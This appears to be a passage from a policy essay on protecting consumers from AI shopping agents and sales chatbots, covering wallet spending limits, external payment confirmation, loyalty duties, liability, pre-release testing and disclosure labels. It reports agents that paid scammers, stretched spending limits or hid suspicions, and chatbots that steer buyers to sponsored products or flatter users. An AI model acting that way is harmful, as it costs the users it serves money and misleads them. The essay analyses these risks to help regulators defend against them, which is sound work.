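The same approach could protect people whose AI agents shop for them. An agent that holds a card number can type it into any website. A safer design would keep the number in a digital wallet that paid only merchants whose identity it had checked. According to the Commission's guidelines, the EU's digital identity wallets can already store verified records of an agent's identity and permissions. Wu and colleagues' agents were much more likely to make a suspicious payment than to hand over a password, so payments need this kind of control most.

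Some of those agents treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. The limit should be set in the wallet or bank account, where the agent cannot reinterpret it, and it should restrict who gets paid as well as how much. A user looking for a flat at up to $500 a month might let the agent spend $20 in total on application fees and require her own approval for anything else. If a fake landlord asked for a $500 deposit, the agent would need her approval to pay it, so she could lose at most $20 without knowing about it.

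If users have to approve every small purchase, they will get annoyed, and many will set such limits too high. Good default settings would help, such as unrestricted purchases from familiar shops and a low limit for new ones.

The EU's cooling-off period generally lets consumers cancel an online purchase within 14 days, which could protect someone whose agent bought the wrong thing. But cancelling is useless if the seller has vanished with the money, so irreversible payments need a delay before they go through. A cooling-off period also does nothing for customers who think the deal was fair, as people with the weaker agent did in Anthropic's market. Two weeks to reconsider would probably have done little for them without a list of recent prices for similar goods.

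### Confirmation from outside the conversation

When an agent asks for approval, the details the user sees should come from a source the agent does not control. An agent may not report its suspicions, as many of Wu and colleagues' agents did not, and a compromised agent might describe a fraudulent payment as routine. The user's bank could show the recipient's verified name, the amount and whether this was the first payment to that account.

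The Commission's guidelines recommend that agents identify themselves as AI to their own users at key steps, such as authorisation. This may remind people to pay attention, but it does not help them judge a payment they are asked to authorise. A user would learn much more from "First payment to this account, opened nine days ago" than from another notice that her agent is AI.

Some checks need no human. For example, companies could by default give every shopping agent the one-sentence warning that worked so well on Wu and colleagues' agents. This would cost almost nothing and protect users who have never heard of the problem. But Wu and colleagues tested the warning on only three models, and scammers who knew about it would try to get around it, so companies should use it in addition to a spending limit.

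### Loyalty and liability for steering

An agent can stay within a spending limit and still spend $100 on the wrong product because a shop paid it a commission. A duty of loyalty would require an agent to act in its user's interests, as a lawyer must for a client, and to refuse payments that conflict with those interests. Based on estimates from Salvi and colleagues' experiment, removing the chatbot's instruction to push sponsored books would have protected shoppers about six times as much as warning them about it.

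The duty should cover an agent that acts for the user or presents itself as an impartial adviser. A seller's agent has to be free to seek a good price for the seller, just as a human salesperson does, but any agent working for the other side should have to make that clear. Users would then know when an agent was not working for them, though they would still have to deal with its sales tactics themselves.

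Loyalty to someone's interests can also conflict with doing what they ask. A person who has quarrelled with a friend may want a chatbot to take their side, and a company could describe flattery as good service. The duty would need to forbid misleading users to please them. It would also need to let an agent make a foolish purchase for a user after pointing out the problem, or companies could use the duty to justify overruling their customers.

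Such a rule would also have a drawback, because commissions and sponsorship can pay for free services. Some people would rather have a free but biased adviser than pay a subscription for one that acts only in their interest. A less restrictive rule would allow sponsored listings but ban hidden instructions to disparage the alternatives.

Liability makes companies pay when their systems mislead people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was easy to prove because the chatbot's statement was in writing and contradicted the airline's policy. Steering is harder to prove, since each sentence the system produces may be true and a customer who overpays by $2.50 may never know.

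Fixed damages would make small claims worth bringing. SB 243 lets a person injured by an operator's violation of the law recover at least $1,000 per violation. But customers cannot sue over steering they have not noticed, so regulators would also need to see the chatbot's instructions, the commissions behind its recommendations and its sales records. An inspector who read the instruction to promote sponsored books would see the steering that most of the warned shoppers failed to report. Damages set too high could lead a company to stop offering recommendations altogether, for example if it owed $1,000 for every slightly biased one.

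### Testing before release and limits on behaviour

Companies could measure how much a new chatbot steers customers before releasing it. They would randomly assign test users to that chatbot or a neutral one, then compare what the two groups bought, how much they paid and how well the products suited them. Financial regulators already run similar tests. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority built a simulated trading platform to test "digital engagement practices", and found that these practices increased trading without improving investors' results.

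Testing the underlying AI model would not be enough, because the shop that uses it writes its own instructions, as Salvi and colleagues did, and can turn a neutral assistant into a salesperson in a few lines. The model's developer should test how readily the model follows instructions to deceive, and a large shop should test the finished chatbot again whenever it makes an important change. Small businesses could use a standard configuration that someone else has already tested.

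The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, offers a possible model for acting on test results. It bans AI systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. A similar rule could ban the release of a shopping agent that repeatedly misled buyers in tests. Such a rule would be harder to enforce, because steering may show up only as an average over thousands of conversations, while an inspector can recognise a forbidden image by looking at it. A regulator would have to specify how much steering to allow.

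Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Overpaying for a book probably falls below that threshold, but EU consumer law also forbids misleading customers about a product's main characteristics.

US states have concentrated on children. In September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide the previous year after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires safety plans. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and companies could face liability for failing to act. *SB 1119*,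 the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version, describes a duty to assess the risks to children every year and reduce them, with a deadline of July 2027.

Other bills would restrict particular techniques. The Washington State Legislature's *ESSB 5984* would require operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from using manipulative techniques to prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would ban certain manipulative features unless an adult user switched them on. This would leave adults a choice and protect those who never open the settings menu, but companies would have an incentive to nag people into switching the features on.

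Such rules need precise definitions. Even Smith and colleagues often disagreed about which replies were manipulative, so a ban on "manipulation" would lead to many disputes. Regulators can more easily check whether a company invented a shortage, hid a commission or told its chatbot to conceal its purpose. Broad rules can also take away things that people value. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to a separate California law against "addictive" social media features, arguing that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from essential information.

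To counter flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could include other people's perspectives, or ask questions that help users think through a dispute before it offers an opinion. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot's attitude had a much larger effect than any banner did later. That does not prove that these changes would work, and users who prefer flattery might move to a competitor. An industry-wide rule would prevent a company from losing customers for improving its chatbot.

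### When a label is enough

Labels have advantages over these measures. A company can add one in an afternoon, it delays nobody, and anyone who disagrees with it can ignore it. A regulator can require one before anyone has defined steering. If a short notice halves the effect of a political chatbot, it would be a mistake to go without one for years while waiting for a better law.

The case for labels is weaker when they replace a better protection. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels may create a false sense of protection. They suggest that a warning could make users feel they understand how the system works, and they cite research in which this feeling made people rely more on AI advice. Companies may also treat a notice as a defence, much as fine print protects sellers from challenges customers could otherwise bring. The Commission's guidelines address this risk by stating that complying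 with Article 50 does not indicate that an AI system is lawful in other respects. Every disclosure law should have a similar clause.

How much evidence a regulator needs for a label should depend on the label's purpose. An identity notice on an AI phone call needs little, because people have a reasonable claim to know what they are talking to even if the knowledge changes nothing. A regulator that relies on a label to reduce a harm should first ask for a randomised trial that measures that harm. For a shopping agent, the trial would compare what people bought and paid with and without the label. Trust scores and the share of people who remember the notice would not be enough. The figures that California's chatbot operators must report from July 2027 would not be enough either, because they cover how often chatbots refer users to crisis services but not whether anyone got help.

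A trial of a label should include honest agents as well as manipulative ones, to show whether the label makes people reject good advice. It should use the label as it will appear in the product and continue until people have seen it many times. The manipulative agents should have the label's text and a chance to explain it away, since real ones will.

The trial also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, researchers would need about 1,170 people in each group, roughly three times as many as Salvi and colleagues had. The regulator should decide in advance how large a benefit would justify relying on the label. A trial that could not detect a benefit of that size should not count as evidence for or against the label.

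The most useful trial would include a third group, whose agent had no label and no instruction to steer. If the label prevented most of the harm that removing the instruction did, the regulator could reasonably require only the label. If it prevented a sixth of that harm, as the ebook figures suggest, the regulator could weigh the remaining harm against the drawbacks of banning the instruction.
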